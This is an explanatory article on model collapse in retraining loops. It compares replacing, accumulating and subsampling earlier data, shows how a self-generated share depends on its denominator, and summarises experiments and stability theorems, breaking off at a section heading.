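# How the share of self-generated data, and keeping or discarding earlier data, shape laboratory self-training and production retraining

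## What a retraining loop is and what can vary in it

In a retraining loop, developers train a language model on text that it or an earlier version of it wrote, then repeat the process with the resulting model. A language model is a program that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. It can also write text, which can then be used for training. Some researchers build these loops to find out whether models get worse when trained on their own writing, and others to make a model better at mathematics or programming. Companies do something similar when they train a new release partly on records of how people used the last one. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) describes the general pattern as training on new data, deploying the model and repeating. It includes chatbots and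 AI assistants among the systems whose deployment changes the data they later learn from.

Self-generated data are training examples written by the model being retrained or by a predecessor. Outside data come from any other source, such as human authors, licensed archives or the web. Many papers call self-generated data "synthetic" and outside data "real", but the terms do not match exactly. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) counts any supervision produced by an automated pipeline as synthetic, including text from a different company's model. A training set can therefore be mostly synthetic but contain very little self-generated data.

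### One round

A round of retraining has four steps. A model produces outputs, say ten thousand answers to programming questions. A person or an automatic rule selects which answers to keep. The developers may mix the selected answers with other data. They then train the next model on the result, and that model writes the answers for the following round.

*Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (2023) describes the loop as an algorithm: fit a model to an original dataset, sample a fixed number of new data points from it, use them in training the next generation, and repeat for a chosen number of generations. In a deployed product, sampling happens through ordinary use, because users supply the questions. The developer then has a deployment trace, which is a record of the request, the model's output and actions, and what followed, such as an edit the user accepted or a program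 that crashed.

Retraining loops can run at different stages of a model's training. The first and by far the largest stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict trillions of tokens of mostly web text. The Allen Institute for AI publishes its data in unusual detail, so its Olmo 3 model family is a useful example. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens meant to strengthen skills such as mathematics and code, then a stage of 50 or 100 billion tokens to extend the length of text the model can handle. These stages produce a base model, which can continue a text but makes a poor assistant.

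Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference tuning, it learns from pairs of a better and a worse answer. In reinforcement learning, it writes answers, a checker or another model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Self-generated data can enter at any of these stages. Research on pretraining loops usually concerns the effects of machine-written text spreading over the web, where no developer selected it for training. In post-training, the developer typically decides which outputs to include.

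### Five settings

Five settings can describe any retraining loop: what share of its training set is self-generated, which earlier data it keeps, how it curates data, whether each round resets the weights or continues from the previous round's, and how much new outside data it adds each round.

The self-generated share is the fraction of a specified training set that the model or its predecessors wrote. Some experimenters use fixed-share mixing, which keeps the proportion of self-generated to outside data the same in every round. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, write the mixture as (1 − λ) parts human data and λ parts output of the current model, so fixed-share mixing keeps λ constant. Dilution means lowering λ by adding outside data.

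The simplest rule for earlier data is replacement, in which each round trains only on the newest self-generated data and discards everything older, including the human-written data the loop began with. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compares it with accumulation, in which each round trains on all earlier data plus the newest output. Under accumulation, the training set and the computation needed grow every round. *Collapse or Thrive?* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) therefore studies a compromise, subsampled accumulation, which keeps all the data but trains each round on a sample of fixed size. All these rules fit the notation of *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Self-Consuming Generative Models* (2024), where every training set is a weighted mixture of the original data and the output of each earlier model. Replacement puts all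 the weight on the latest model's output, while accumulation with equal batches gives the original data and each model's output the same weight.

Curation is any rule that decides which outputs enter training. A plain laboratory loop has no such rule and trains on every text it samples. Stricter loops keep a solution only if its final answer is correct or its code passes tests. This check adds information from outside the model even when the model wrote every token of the example, so two training sets that are both 100% self-generated can differ greatly in how much outside information they contain.

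Developers must also choose which weights each round starts from. In a restart, they return to the original base model each time or, as Gerstgrasser and colleagues do, train a new model from random weights. In a continuation, they resume training from the previous round's weights. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) defines a continuation loop in which model t is model t − 1 after further training on a corpus that model t − 1 wrote. Continued training changes a model whatever the text, so the study also trains a control series of models from the same starting point on the same number of tokens of fresh human text.

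This choice changes what "replacement" means. Under replacement, a newly initialised model is never trained on human-written text, while a model that continues from its predecessor's weights still carries the effects of earlier training on human text, even if that text is no longer in the training set. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Position* that, to their knowledge, no frontier model had come from a chain in which each model starts from its predecessor's weights. Their paper is about pretraining, however, and post-training may differ.

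Self-generated data is on-policy when it comes from the same model version that is now training on it. Reinforcement learning typically uses on-policy data, because the model writes answers, learns from their scores and writes again. Traces from last year's release are self-generated but not on-policy for this year's model.

The last thing that can vary is whether new outside data enters the loop. *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* (2024) lists three standard loops from earlier work, two of which differ in this way. The synthetic augmentation loop reuses a fixed set of real data alongside the model's output, while the fresh data loop draws new real data every round. A formula that includes only the proportion of real data does not distinguish between these two loops.

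### The arithmetic of shares

Suppose a loop starts with one batch of human-written data, adds a batch of the same size from the newest model each round, discards nothing and takes in no other data. If the initial training counts as round 1, the training set at round n has n batches and the original data make up 1/n of it, or half at round 2, a tenth at round 10 and a hundredth at round 100. Although the amount of original data stays the same, its share falls towards zero, as Kazdan and colleagues point out for their own version of the loop.

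The table works through an invented example with batches of 10,000 examples, where the subsample is a uniform random draw.

| Rule | Training set at round 10 | Outside examples in it | Self-generated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 10,000 | 0 | 100% |
| Accumulation | 100,000 | 10,000 | 90% |
| Subsampled accumulation | 10,000 | about 1,000 | about 90% |
| Fixed-share mixing, half and half | 10,000 | 5,000 | 50% |

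Accumulation and subsampled accumulation have the same share of self-generated data, but accumulation trains the model on ten times as much human-written data. Kazdan and colleagues test whether the proportion or the absolute quantity of human-written data matters more. A report that gives only a percentage cannot answer that question.

Production differs from this picture if outside data keep arriving. If each release adds H units of outside data and S units of traces, the self-generated share of each addition is S/(H + S). If the pool began with N units of outside data, the self-generated share of the whole pool after k releases is kS/(N + k(H + S)), which rises towards S/(H + S) without reaching it. With N = 8, H = 3 and S = 1, traces are a quarter of each addition, but about 8% of the pool after one release and about 23% after twenty.

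When H is zero, this becomes the 1/n loop, in which the ceiling is 100% and the original data's share shrinks toward zero. Hardt uses the complementary ratio, the fresh share of each round's additions. In his idealised model, where every round fits its data perfectly, that ratio determines how fast the starting model's influence fades. In practice, nothing keeps H and S constant. If a company's usage grows faster than its supply of human text, the ceiling rises.

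### A share depends on its denominator

Suppose a developer has 10 billion tokens of deployment traces. In a pretraining corpus of 15 trillion tokens, the size Schaeffer and colleagues give for Meta's Llama 3, the traces would be about 0.07% of the total. Post-training sets are far smaller. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) cites published figures of 8 trillion tokens for SmolLM3's first stage and 37.5 billion for its post-training, and of 5.93 trillion and 45 billion for Olmo 3. Post-training sets also vary a great deal in size. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) gives 47.6 billion tokens for the fine-tuning set of its reasoning model and 3.4 billion for that of its plain assistant. If the traces were added to the larger set, they would be about 17% of the result; if added to the smaller one, about 75%. The traces' share therefore depends on the dataset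 they are added to, and it doesn't measure how strongly they affect the model.

The unit of counting matters as well. In Olmo 3's midtraining mix, a source of question-and-answer cards made from Reddit posts supplies 5.9% of the tokens but 101 million of the 236 million documents, or 43%, because each card is short. The sources that Ettinger and colleagues mark as synthetic add up to roughly 58% of that mix by tokens and 82% by documents. (Several carry the names of other developers' models, such as Gemini, so these are not self-generated shares.)

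A training set can differ in composition from the pool it is drawn from. One synthetic source makes up 22% of Olmo 3's midtraining pool but 5% of the mix that the developers trained on. Repeating a source also changes its share. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists each source's raw tokens, number of passes, and "effective" tokens after repetition, and computes shares from the effective tokens. Some sources in its tables get zero passes. A developer may keep such data for years without training on them, so it is useful to ask what a retraining round used as well as what the company stored.

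A trace includes the user's request and perhaps the contents of files, neither of which the model wrote. The token total for Olmo Hybrid's fine-tuning sets includes "masked" tokens such as prompts, which the model reads but does not learn to reproduce. A count of trace tokens will overstate the self-generated part unless it excludes text the model did not write.

### What model collapse means

Model collapse is degradation over rounds of training on self-generated data. In Hardt's idealised setting, a model that trains only on its own output does not change, because with unlimited samples and a perfect fit, each model is a copy of the last. Real loops meet neither condition. Xie and Hu list three sources of error that build up over rounds: the sample is finite, the model cannot represent the data exactly, and the training procedure does not find the best available fit.

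A finite sample can miss a rare phrase by chance. Suppose a phrase appears in one text in a thousand, and a model with exactly the right frequencies writes a thousand texts. The chance that none contains the phrase is 0.999 to the power 1,000, or about 37%. If that happens, the developers have discarded all older data, and the next model copies the frequencies in its training set, the phrase is lost permanently. If the developers had kept the older data, the phrase would still be in the training set, which is one reason to expect that keeping data changes the outcome.

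Beyond this basic meaning, researchers define collapse differently, often without noticing. Schaeffer and colleagues annotated 28 publications and found eight definitions. Three concern the model's average error on real data, often called test loss: a catastrophic rise, any rise, or a rise without limit. Four concern the model's output: shrinking variety, the loss or blurring of whole categories, the disappearance of rare cases, or the appearance of material that the original data would never contain. The eighth is a change in how much a model gains from additional data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues define collapse as "notably worsening error" in their experiments and as error that grows to infinity in their mathematics. If a loop's test loss rises by a third and then levels off, the model has collapsed under one of these definitions but not another, so a claim that a model "collapsed" is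 hard to interpret unless the measure is specified.

### The usual contrast between laboratory and production

The common account is that the worst laboratory results do not carry over to production, because laboratory loops delete all data after each round and train the next model only on its predecessor's output, while developers keep their old data and add to them. Schaeffer and colleagues argue this at length, calling the deletion assumption "highly unrealistic" because nobody erases the internet after training a model. Hardt writes, "Practical pipelines rarely discard data."

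The claim is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than its frequent repetition suggests. Hardt cites Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who rely on the growth of Meta's training sets from 1.4 trillion tokens for Llama 1 to 2 trillion for Llama 2 and 15 trillion for Llama 3. They say human and machine text are "presumably" accumulating in these sets. But the growth doesn't show which older data Meta kept, or how much of the new material its own models wrote. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, *Collapse or Thrive?* and *Position* also share several authors, so their agreement doesn't come from three independent groups.

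The argument is also mainly about pretraining on web text, and Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that critics might fault them for neglecting other settings. One such setting is post-training on usage data, where some products train only on fresh data. Many laboratory experiments, meanwhile, keep earlier data or train only on checked answers. The contrast between laboratory and production training therefore depends on what each training set contained, and both sides of it have to be tested case by case.

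## Discarding or keeping earlier data: the replacement and accumulation experiments

Much of the concern about model collapse goes back to one fine-tuning experiment. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, took OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta with 125 million weights, and trained it further on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64, which gave them a machine-written corpus the size of the original. They trained the next model on that corpus, had it write another, and so on. (The results circulated as a preprint in 2023, a year before *Nature* published them.)

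They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of next tokens that a model treats as equally plausible, so lower is better. OPT-125M scored 115 on wikitext2 before fine-tuning and 34 after fine-tuning on the original articles. One version of the loop then used replacement and kept none of the articles as training text. Shumailov and colleagues reported a degradation of "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which could mean a rise from 20 to 28 or a rise of between 20 and 28 points. Schaeffer and colleagues, working from the 2023 plots, describe an initial rise and then a plateau 12.5% to 50% above the first model's perplexity. The other version put a random 10% of the original data back into the training set every round, and performance fell only slightly. But it also made ten passes over the data instead of five, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the retained 10%.

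Even the replacement version used some human text. Each round of fine-tuning began from a pretrained model, and each machine-written passage continued a block of a real article. But the loop was harsher than it would have been with ordinary sampling, because the researchers generated text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations and so passes over unusual ones.

The same paper contains a proof for a much simpler model, a Gaussian (a bell curve defined by its mean and variance). If each round fits a Gaussian to a fixed number of points and draws the next round's points from the fit, the variance shrinks to zero with probability 1, while the expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit. The proof assumes each round uses only the newest model's output. A misprint in the original article obscured this assumption until Shumailov and colleagues published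 an *Author Correction* (2025).

### Small language models trained from scratch

Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested whether the damage came from self-generated data itself or from discarding the older data. They pretrained a model for one pass on TinyStories, a corpus of 470 million tokens of short stories at a kindergarten reading level. They then sampled a new corpus of the same size from that model and either replaced the old corpus with it or added it to the old one. The next model started from random weights, so one round could affect the next only through the training data. They used a 9-million-parameter model with the GPT-2 design and models of 12, 42 and 125 million parameters with the Llama 2 design.

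GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so the "real" data in this experiment are not human text. They still count as outside data because no model in the loop produced them. The stories are also unusually uniform, with simple plots and a small vocabulary, and contain few rare facts or phrasings that a loop could lose. The corpus is therefore a weak test of whether accumulation protects rare material.

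The table gives the loss on held-out stories. The last column is a control in which the training set grew as fast as under accumulation but contained only text from the latest model.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 4, accumulation | Round 4, replacement | Round 4, enlarged self-generated set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9M | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.18 |
| GPT-2, 9M, temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | – |
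| GPT-2, 9M, a fifth of the data | 2.56 | 2.28 | 3.21 | 2.91 |
| Llama 2, 12M | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 | – |
| Llama 2, 42M | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 | – |
| Llama 2, 125M | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | – |

Replacement raised the loss for every model, while accumulation lowered it. By round 10 of replacement, the 9M model's loss had reached 2.91, a perplexity of about 18, up from about 6 in round 1. The size of the training set explains part of the difference between the two methods. In the control, enlarging the 9M model's self-generated set lowered its loss from 2.39 to 2.18, about a third of the way to the 1.74 reached with accumulation. The run with a fifth of the data gives the same fraction. The other two thirds came from the original stories and earlier models' output in the accumulated set.

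Sampling temperature had a large effect under replacement. Temperature controls how strongly sampling favours probable tokens. At 1.0 the text follows the model's own probabilities, and at 0.3 it keeps mostly to the likeliest words. With temperature 0.3, the loss under replacement reached 9.85 by round 10. Under accumulation, changing the temperature made almost no difference by round 4.

One pass over TinyStories had left these models undertrained, and under accumulation, later models train on more text and so take more training steps. Their falling losses are therefore not evidence that self-generated stories taught them something new. In the runs on a fifth of the data, one pass over the original stories gave a loss of 2.56, and accumulating three batches of machine-written stories lowered it to 2.28. Three passes over the same original stories, with no machine-written text, helped more,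 giving a loss of 1.99.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues ran the same comparison on a model that generates the three-dimensional shapes of drug molecules, starting from 40,000 examples. Over eight rounds, the loss stayed roughly constant under accumulation. Under replacement, nearly all the damage came in the first round of training on generated shapes, so even replacement does not always make a model steadily worse.

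### Why accumulation limits the error in linear regression

Gerstgrasser and colleagues looked for a mathematical explanation in linear regression, where they could follow the error through every round. Each example consists of d input numbers, x, and an output y = x·w\* + noise, where w\* is the list of d true coefficients and the noise has variance σ². A batch has T examples. The learner estimates w\* by least squares, which minimises the sum of squared prediction errors. To create a self-generated batch, the researchers reuse the same inputs, compute outputs from the latest estimate and add fresh noise of the same variance.

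Write ŵ₁ for the first estimate. It equals w\* + e₁, where e₁ is the error caused by the noise in the first batch. For standardised, independent inputs and T of at least d + 2, the expected squared size of e₁ is

c = σ²d / (T − d − 1).

The error is larger when the data are noisier or there are more coefficients to estimate, and smaller when there are more examples.

Under replacement, the second learner is trained only on outputs from ŵ₁ plus new noise, so it obtains ŵ₂ = ŵ₁ + e₂. After n rounds the estimate is w\* + e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ. These errors are independent and average to zero, so the estimate's expected squared error is the sum of their expected squares, c·n. Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe had already proved this result, and the accumulation analysis builds on their framework.

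Under accumulation, the learner in round n has n batches with identical inputs. Least squares then gives the average of the estimates that the n batches would produce separately. The first n − 1 batches average to ŵₙ₋₁, because that is how the previous round computed it. The newest batch alone would give ŵₙ₋₁ + eₙ. Averaging all n gives

ŵₙ = [(n − 1)ŵₙ₋₁ + ŵₙ₋₁ + eₙ] / n = ŵₙ₋₁ + eₙ/n.

Only one of the n batches contains the new noise, so only 1/n of the new error reaches the new estimate. Test error is a squared quantity, so round i adds c/i² to it. The total is c(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²), which never exceeds c·π²/6 (about 1.645c), however many rounds follow.

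In the control with an enlarged self-generated set, the learner in round n has n batches, all from the previous model. Their noise is independent, so averaging them reduces the expected squared error added in that round from c to c/n. After n rounds, the total expected squared error is c(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n), which grows without limit, roughly as the logarithm of n.

| Round | Replacement | Enlarged self-generated set | Accumulation |
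|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1c | 1c | 1c |
| 4 | 4c | 2.08c | 1.42c |
| 10 | 10c | 2.93c | 1.55c |
| 100 | 100c | 5.19c | 1.63c |

The formula for ŵₙ also shows why the share of original data is a poor measure of their influence. At round 100 the original batch makes up 1% of the training set, but the estimate is still ŵ₁, the fit to the original data, plus ninety-nine corrections, each smaller on average than the last. The original data keep their influence because every later batch came from a model that had already been trained on them. For the same reason, round i's error permanently keeps its weight of 1/i, even as batch i becomes a smaller part of the pool.

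The three rules rank in the same order as in the language-model experiment, but the sizes of the effects differ. At round 4 in the regression, enlarging the self-generated set removes about three quarters of the gap between replacement and accumulation, compared with a third for the 9M model. Discarding the original stories therefore hurt the language model more than the theory would suggest. The theory also predicts that accumulation makes the model somewhat worse, whereas the language models improved, probably because of the extra training steps. The regression excludes such effects by design. Its learner always finds the best fit and the true relationship is linear, so the only source of error is the finite sample.

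### How fast a purely self-generated set would have to grow

A developer who discards old data could try to compensate by generating more each round. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) calculates how much more is needed. In its simplest example, each round estimates the mean of a Gaussian from points that the previous round's model generated, which adds an error whose variance is 1 divided by the number of points. These variances add up over the rounds, and their total stays finite only if the number of points grows fast enough. Growth in proportion to the round number t is just too slow, which is why the enlarged set in the regression failed. Growth in proportion to t^(1+s) is enough for any s above zero.

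That requires generating much more new data than accumulation does. If the number of examples grows as t^1.1, the hundredth round needs about 158 times the original number, all newly generated. Accumulation needs only one new batch in that round, though it still has to train on a hundred batches.

Xu and colleagues then add a bias, so that every round's estimate errs in the same direction as well as at random. The dataset must now grow faster than t², reaching more than 10,000 times its original size by round 100, because errors in a constant direction add up over the rounds instead of partly cancelling as random errors do.

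The distinction also matters for accumulation, where the π²/6 bound holds only because the errors in the derivation average to zero. If every batch in the regression carried the same bias b in addition to its random error, round n would add b/n to the estimate, and the sum b(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) would grow slowly but without limit.

Kazdan and colleagues prove a result of this kind for kernel density estimation, a method that places a small bump on every data point and adds the bumps to estimate where data are likely to fall. Sampling from this estimate randomly shifts points around their old positions, so each round spreads the data further. With bumps of constant width, the loss eventually diverges even under accumulation. The divergence is extremely slow, and it disappears if the bumps narrow as the dataset grows, which is how statisticians normally set them. In their experiments on four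 toy datasets, accumulation sometimes lowered the loss on held-out data for a while, because the generated points filled gaps between the original ones.

Systematic error may also explain the exception that Gerstgrasser and colleagues found with images. They trained variational autoencoders, networks that learn to compress an image into a short code and reconstruct it, on CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photographs of faces. Under replacement, the models ended up generating essentially a single face. The decline was much slower under accumulation, but test error still rose from round to round. The generated faces continued to vary in major respects such as gender, but lost glasses and accessories. The same model could still reproduce glasses and hats when given real photographs to reconstruct, so it had kept the ability to represent these details even though it rarely generated them.

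If an autoencoder smooths away fine detail in every round, it repeats the same sort of error, and the regression bound would not apply. This explanation is a conjecture, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues leave the cause open. They mention an earlier image study by Martínez and colleagues, with a different architecture and a much smaller dataset, in which quality fell quickly despite accumulation. A curve that rises slowly over a handful of rounds cannot show whether the error is bounded or grows logarithmically, because the two look much alike that early.

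### Fine-tuning Gemma 2, and training on a fixed-size sample

Kazdan and colleagues repeated the comparison in three settings that the 2024 *Nature* paper had used but the TinyStories study did not cover: Gaussians, kernel density estimation and the fine-tuning of an existing language model. The fine-tuning experiment is the closest to post-training. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, on HelpSteer2, an instruction-following dataset from Nvidia. Under replacement, each round trained on about 12,500 examples from the previous model, while under accumulation the training set grew by about 12,500 examples a round. Over ten rounds, the loss on held-out HelpSteer2 data rose under replacement and stayed stable under accumulation for all three model sizes.

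This extends the finding to models more than two hundred times larger than the largest in the TinyStories runs. But the measure is still average loss on held-out text, and a fine-tuned assistant's loss could stay stable while its answers became less varied or less useful.

For a one-dimensional Gaussian, Kazdan and colleagues found the exact limit. Start with n points from a distribution with variance σ₀² and add n generated points each round. In round k, the expected variance of the fitted model falls by a factor of 1 − 1/(nk²). The k² appears for the same reason as in the regression: the newest batch is one part in k of the pool. Multiplying all these factors together, for infinitely many rounds, gives a final expected variance of

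σ₀² · sin(π/√n) / (π/√n).

With 10 points a round, about 84% of the original variance remains indefinitely, and with 100 points about 98%. The expected squared error of the mean approaches exactly the variance lost. Under replacement with the same estimator, the expected variance would be multiplied by 1 − 1/n every round. After a hundred rounds of 100 points it would be 37% of the original and still falling towards zero. That timescale is consistent with *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024), which found that a Gaussian's spread vanishes after roughly as many rounds as there are points in each sample.

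Kazdan and colleagues also tested subsampled accumulation, in which each model trains on a fixed-size sample of the pool. They used five settings: the three above, linear regression, and pretraining on TinyStories. In all five, the loss was between the losses for replacement and accumulation.

In the abstract, Kazdan and colleagues report "slow and gradual rather than explosive degradation", but in the body of the paper they write that losses under subsampling typically level off, at a higher plateau than under full accumulation. Both descriptions can be true if the loss rises slowly and then flattens. The difference matters for a long-running loop, because slow degradation with no limit eventually ruins a model. Schaeffer and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the experiment, say that the loss "appears to stabilize" but that nobody has proved it.

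The regression argument gives some reason to expect a plateau. A model trained on a fixed-size sample has the full error of a small sample, and this error doesn't shrink from round to round. But the model's output is only one of n batches in the pool, so about 1/n of that error passes into the pool. The small-sample error therefore affects each model but doesn't build up over rounds. This is a sketch, not a proof, and it again assumes that errors average to zero.

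### The number of outside examples and their proportion

To find out which of the two matters more, Kazdan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B on HelpSteer2 and generated 100,000 responses with it. They discarded responses longer than 512 tokens, which left 55,000. They then fine-tuned Gemma on many mixtures of 128 to 12,000 original examples and up to about 40,000 generated ones, and recorded the test loss for each.

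Both the number of original examples and their proportion helped predict test loss. A statistical model using only the number (in the form 1/√n) accounted for 59% of the variation in test loss, and one using only the logarithm of the proportion accounted for 34%. On this evidence the number is the better single predictor, but each improved the prediction when added to a model that already included the other.

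Adding around 1,000 generated examples lowered the loss when there were 1,024 or fewer original ones, but with more originals, adding generated examples almost always raised it. Kazdan and colleagues found cases in which a smaller set of only original data worked better than a mixture with ten times as many original examples. A team with plenty of good outside data could therefore gain more from removing self-generated examples than from collecting more outside ones.

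The measured benefit at the low end may be too large, because the model that wrote the supplement had trained on HelpSteer2. If it saw the whole dataset, its responses could carry information from thousands of examples into a mixture that officially contained 128. A developer who had only 128 examples could not produce that supplement. The experiment also covers only one round of training on generated data, so it cannot show how large a fixed share of such data a loop can tolerate over many rounds.

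### Is replacement an unrealistic assumption?

Schaeffer and colleagues use these results as part of their argument that forecasts should give more weight to studies that match how leading developers pretrain on web data. They believe five conditions describe this practice: computing power grows, datasets grow, data quality improves, machine-written text accumulates alongside older text, and the proportion of human text declines. Replacement studies match these conditions poorly because they delete the older text. After weighting the studies this way, they conclude that average loss on real data will neither rise catastrophically nor grow without limit.

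The central point of this argument is persuasive for web pretraining. They chose pretraining because earlier work had mostly examined what would happen once models wrote much of the web, and because a failed pretraining run is so expensive. But their description of the earlier literature is too sweeping when they say that several early papers assume each model trains solely on its predecessor's output. Gerstgrasser and colleagues, in their own review, say that one of these papers (Alemohammad and colleagues, 2023) also tested loops with a permanent set of real images and with new real images every round. The best-known replacement paper, as described above, also had a version that kept 10% of the original data.

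The two camps also recommend somewhat different things. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) summarizes the later work as a proposal to "retain some fraction" of the human data and augment it. That describes the 10% variant well enough, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues kept all of the original data and every earlier model's output, and their bound depends on doing so.

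In a section on alternative views, Schaeffer and colleagues concede that readers might find their five conditions inaccurate, overemphasised or likely to change. Readers might also object that their paper leaves out important settings other than pretraining, or dispute how they classified other papers. A cautious observer could argue that preparing for collapse is a small burden compared with the harm of letting poor machine-written text fill the web. They call these points valid and do not answer them in detail. Of these objections, the one about other settings matters most for retraining on usage data, because there a company does decide what to delete.

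They are less optimistic about rare material than about average loss. They expect some of the rare cases in real data to disappear, and say nobody knows how many or how quickly. They add that, to their knowledge, no research had examined how the choice between replacement and accumulation affects any measure of collapse other than average loss. This is a serious gap in the case for accumulation. A model can lose an uncommon dialect or an obscure fact with hardly any effect on its average loss, because such things seldom occur in the test set.

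Timescales show the same contrast, with rare items disappearing long before total collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues consider a model that learns only how often each item occurs and trains under replacement. The expected number of rounds before it produces only one item is proportional to the dataset's size multiplied by its entropy, a measure of variety. For a dataset as large as the public web, they estimate that developers could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse. Suresh and colleagues show that the time before a word disappears from a loop's output is roughly proportional to the number of times it occurred in the original corpus. A word with ten occurrences will disappear about a thousand times sooner than one with ten thousand, so a larger corpus protects a rare word only if it contains more instances of that word.

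### One figure, two verdicts

Whether an experiment shows collapse can depend on how collapse is defined. Schaeffer and colleagues illustrate this with StyleGAN2, an image generator that Alemohammad and colleagues trained repeatedly on a fixed set of real face photographs plus a growing supply of generated ones. They scored it by Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares statistical features of generated and real images and is lower when the two are more alike. The distance had doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off.

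Alemohammad and colleagues concluded that the fixed real photographs only delayed an inevitable decline. Gerstgrasser and colleagues reproduced the same figure in their appendix and concluded that accumulation had prevented collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues trace the disagreement to definitions, since the first group implicitly counted any increase in error as collapse and the second counted only an increase without limit. The doubling of the error would matter more to someone deciding whether to release the fifth model than an assurance that the error has a limit.

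An average over many runs can be similarly misleading. Xu and colleagues simulated a loop that repeatedly estimates the variance of a Gaussian from 100 points, and ran it 10,000 times. After 500 rounds, the variance had fallen from 1 to below 0.05 in more than 70% of the runs, so the typical model had lost nearly all its variety. Yet the average squared error was very large, because the variance had grown enormously in a few rare runs, to more than 10,000 in the most extreme one. A theorem about expected error mostly reflects those rare runs, but a company training one sequence of models would most likely see a loss of variety.

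### Loops that keep every output

None of these loops filters outputs for quality before training on them. Gerstgrasser and colleagues add every sampled story to the pool, and Kazdan and colleagues filter out only long responses. Both groups describe this as pessimistic because developers filter their data heavily. The questions Gerstgrasser and colleagues leave for later work include human filtering and the arrival of new real data in each round.

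Filtering could make a loop safer. If a checker rejects the garbled sentences that appear in late rounds of replacement, the next model never learns from them, and replacement might then do far less harm than it did on TinyStories. None of the replacement runs in these papers used filtering, so this is untested here. The damage in those runs could have come from discarding the old data or from admitting bad new data, and the only remedy tested was keeping the old data.

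A filter can also make things worse. The limits on error under accumulation rest on the assumption that each new batch differs from the current model only at random, but a filter deliberately shifts each batch in a chosen direction, round after round. This improves the model if the filter selects for correct answers, but narrows its output if the filter selects for a popular style. The 1.645c bound on random error does not apply to a bias that every round repeats.

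## How large a fixed share of self-generated data a loop tolerates

Published limits for the self-generated share under fixed-share mixing vary widely. One theorem guarantees a stable loop when less than a third of the training set is self-generated, while another analysis finds that one synthetic example in a thousand can do lasting harm. The results are compatible because the first concerns behavior over many rounds and the second concerns the effect of enlarging the training set.

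### A guarantee below one third

Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, analysed a continuation loop, in which each round of training resumes from the current weights. The developer keeps the same n real examples throughout. In each round, the current model generates λn new examples, which replace any from the previous round, and then trains on the real and generated examples together.

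Here λ is the ratio of generated to real data, not the self-generated share, for which Xie and Hu use the same letter. The share is λ/(1 + λ), so λ = 1 means half the training set and λ = 1/2 means a third. The theorem guarantees stability if

λ(1 + Lε/α) < 1/2.

The other symbols describe the model near θ\*, the best weights it could reach with unlimited real data. The error ε is the Wasserstein distance between the model's output at θ\* and the real data (roughly how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other). The curvature α measures how sharply the fit to real data worsens as the weights move away from θ\*. L limits how much this curvature can vary between neighbouring data points.

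The term Lε/α, or k for short, is therefore a penalty for a model that cannot represent the data exactly. In terms of the share, the condition becomes

self-generated share < 1/(3 + 2k).

With k = 0 the limit is one third, and with k = 1 it is one fifth. For a large neural network, k would be very hard to measure.

"Stable" means that weights starting close enough to θ\* move towards it, though the theorem doesn't specify how close. If q is the left side of the condition, each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most about q/(1 − q). This factor is 1/3 at q = 1/4 and reaches 1 at q = 1/2, where the guarantee ends. The paper's conclusion gives the limit on q as 1, but the factor could exceed 1 when q is above 1/2.

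The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and in a simple case it is much stricter than it needs to be. Suppose k = 0 and samples are unlimited. Close to θ\*, the real examples pull the new weights towards θ\* and the generated ones pull them towards the current weights θₜ, each in proportion to its number. The new weights are therefore the weighted average (θ\* + λθₜ)/(1 + λ), so each round multiplies the distance to θ\* by λ/(1 + λ), which is the self-generated share. A loop with a 90% share keeps 90% of its error each round and still converges. In this case every share below 100% is stable, and the one-third limit comes from the bounds used in the proof.

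Bertrand and colleagues tested the loop on 50,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10 and 70,000 faces from FFHQ, using two kinds of image generator. Training on generated images alone ruined quality in every case. On CIFAR-10, a diffusion model remained stable at every ratio up to λ = 1, beyond the theorem's limit. On the faces, the same type of model was stable only when λ was below 0.5, as measured by Fréchet Inception Distance, although sample faces from a loop using equal parts real and generated images looked about as good as those from retraining on real photographs.

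Over successive rounds, the diffusion models produced a wider variety of images, but the individual images became less faithful to the real ones. The other generator showed the opposite trend on CIFAR-10.

### How much error one round passes to the next

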